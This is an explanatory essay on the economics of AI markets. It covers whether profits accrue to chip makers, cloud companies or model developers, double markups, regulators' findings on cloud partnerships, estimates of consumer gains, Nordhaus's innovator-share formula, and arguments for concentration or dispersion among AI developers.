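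Model providers also pay cloud companies. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, and close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors. OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft more than its entire revenue. Microsoft's profit was less than these payments because it had to buy chips and electricity to provide the service.

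### How expensive chips can make every model expensive

AI model providers could charge high and similar prices because their suppliers have market power. The table breaks down the price of a million tokens in three imaginary markets, each with several identical model providers.

| | Competition at both levels | Only the chip maker has market power | Only the model providers have market power |
|---|---|---|---|
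| Cost of making the chips | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Chip maker's economic profit | none | $1.50 | none |
| Providers' other costs, including training | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Providers' economic profit | none | none | $1.50 |
| Price of a million tokens | $1.00 | $2.50 | $2.50 |

Providers would all charge $2.50 whether they or the chip maker had the market power, so a customer couldn't tell which had it by comparing their prices. If the chip maker was taking the profit, breaking up the largest provider would not help users, but a new chip supplier would help them a great deal, because competing providers would pass the saving on.

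Dependence on Nvidia could explain why AI is expensive in general, but not why OpenAI and Anthropic have sometimes charged exactly the same for their top models, because providers depend on Nvidia to different degrees. Google designs its own chips, and Anthropic rents many of its chips from Google and Amazon.

If the chip maker and the provider both have market power, users pay two markups. In a hypothetical market, nobody buys at $10, every $1 off the price sells another million units, and each unit costs $2 to produce. One firm that made both the chips and the model would charge $6 and earn $16 million. With two separate monopolists, the chip maker would charge the provider $6, the provider would charge users $8, and their combined profit would be only $12 million. A company like Google, which makes both, may therefore be able to offer lower prices than a provider that buys its chips from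 a monopolist.

Such a company could also favour its own models by giving rival developers less computing or worse terms, and competition authorities have focused on this danger. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), staff of the US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for the developers to switch clouds and give the cloud companies sensitive information about them, but did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

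Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in its 2025 cloud services market investigation that Amazon and Microsoft both had significant market power in cloud computing. It also found that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year and that both companies had earned returns above their cost of capital for years. No authority has made a comparable finding about the developers of AI models.

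### What users gain beyond what they pay

Company accounts don't show how much users gain, because someone who would have paid $100 for a $20 subscription adds only $20 to revenue. In 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated this gain by offering Americans varying payments to give up generative AI tools for a month. On average, users would need about $98 to do so. For about 82 million adult users, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion in American revenue from generative AI at the leading providers. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* put the annual gain at $172 billion by early 2026.

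The averages may overstate what a typical person gains, because a few people who name very large sums can raise them. People also tend to demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. Some of the value may come from keeping up with others. A student might want $100 to stop using AI while classmates continue, but much less if the whole class stopped. But the surveys covered personal use, so they leave out most of what businesses gain and the lower prices their customers may eventually pay.

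These estimates value AI as a whole, so they do not show how much any one provider could charge. Someone who would want $98 to go without every AI tool for a month might accept $3 to move from ChatGPT to Claude. The $98 limits what a monopolist could charge, but two companies with similar products can each charge only a little more than the other. A large gain for users is therefore no evidence that today's prices are as low as they could be.

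### How little past innovators kept

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of new technology as economic profit. Nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices. Nordhaus based the estimate on the relationship between productivity and profits in American business between 1948 and 2001.

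Two estimates lie behind this figure. Innovators captured only about 7% of the gain at first, and their profits from it then shrank by about 20% a year as others copied them. If an innovation produces the same benefit every year, the innovators' share of its present value is

α × r/(r + λ)

where α is the share they capture at first, λ is the rate at which their profits shrink and r is the discount rate. With α at 7%, λ at 20% and r at 9%, the result is 2.2%. Innovators who captured 30% at first would end up with about 9%. If they started at 7% but their profits shrank by only 5% a year, they would keep 4.5%.

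Cheap models from China suggest that rivals copy AI quickly, so the 20% may be too low for a typical model. But providers of closed models have protection that many earlier inventors lacked, because customers see only the model's output and can't take it apart to see how it works, as a competitor could with a machine. A provider could also capture much more than it would as a seller by keeping its best model for itself and using it to compete with its own customers.

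Nordhaus's 2.2% is an average over the whole economy, and some innovators kept a far larger share. Even 2.2% of a valuable enough innovation can be a vast sum. If Anthropic's $2 trillion valuation consisted entirely of profits from innovation, and Anthropic kept 2.2% of the value it created, that value would be about $91 trillion, not far below the world's annual output. Investors who paid that price must expect AI to be extraordinarily valuable, or expect its makers to keep a larger share than past innovators did.

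### The case for concentration

*Concentrating Intelligence* (2025), by Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, describes fierce competition among AI developers but argues that the technology favours large firms in the long run. A model that costs $10 billion to train costs a firm $100 per customer if it has 100 million customers, and $1,000 if it has 10 million. The same general model can write code, answer legal questions and tutor children, so the largest developers can also spread their costs over many industries.

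Scarce computing power adds to this advantage. A company with more revenue can reserve more chips, train a better model and attract still more revenue. Few newcomers could raise the sums that established firms invest. The OECD reports that the five largest American technology firms invested $400 billion in 2025 and were likely to invest $660 billion in 2026.

Korinek and Vipra's other concern is that developers can use AI to build better AI. The leading companies take the idea seriously. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic treats it as the core of its business plan in its prospectus and warns that it will lose to its rivals if the effort fails.

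A lead in AI may not give a company a permanent monopoly. Suppose the leader makes twice as much progress in each six-month period as in the one before, and its closest rival follows the same path six months behind. In arbitrary units, the leader's ability goes from 1 to 3, 7 and 15. The rival stays six months behind, but the gap in ability widens from 2 to 4 and then to 8. Customers whose work needs the best model would have to buy from the leader, while those satisfied with level 7 could wait six months and buy from either company. The leader would pull further ahead if it used its profits to buy up the chips its rival needed, and the rival would catch up if copying was faster than inventing.

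### The case for dispersion

The evidence so far fits dispersed gains among model developers better than concentrated ones. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over the same period, its quality-adjusted price index for these models fell by nearly 80%. Open-weight models, which now process most of the tokens on OpenRouter, let companies sell AI without paying to train it.

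The OECD also tracks which developers offer the best available quality at some price. Their number has risen from two to eight in about three years, and they typically hold such a position for only a few months. This is good evidence that no company has a secure lead. But one developer may be the best choice at $10 per million tokens and another at 20 cents, so a customer who needs the expensive model may have only one or two places to buy it. Users may also save less than the fall in token prices suggests, because agents use far more tokens per task.

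Despite these signs of competition, the OECD calls the risks "real, persistent and expected to intensify". It is most concerned about the supply of chips and cloud services, where three companies had 74% of the world market in 2023, and about firms that own several stages of production. It advises governments to watch partnerships and acquisitions closely and to make it easier for users to switch. It warns that acting too early could discourage innovation, but that a few firms could become too well established for remedies to work if governments wait too long. Countries without their own developers can still gain from using AI, but the OECD expects them to receive little of the profit from making it.

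More competition among model developers might not reduce chip makers' profits. Open-weight models need chips too, and every new developer is another bidder for them. If chips remain scarce and Nvidia keeps most of the market, strong competition could lower developers' margins while Nvidia's stay high.
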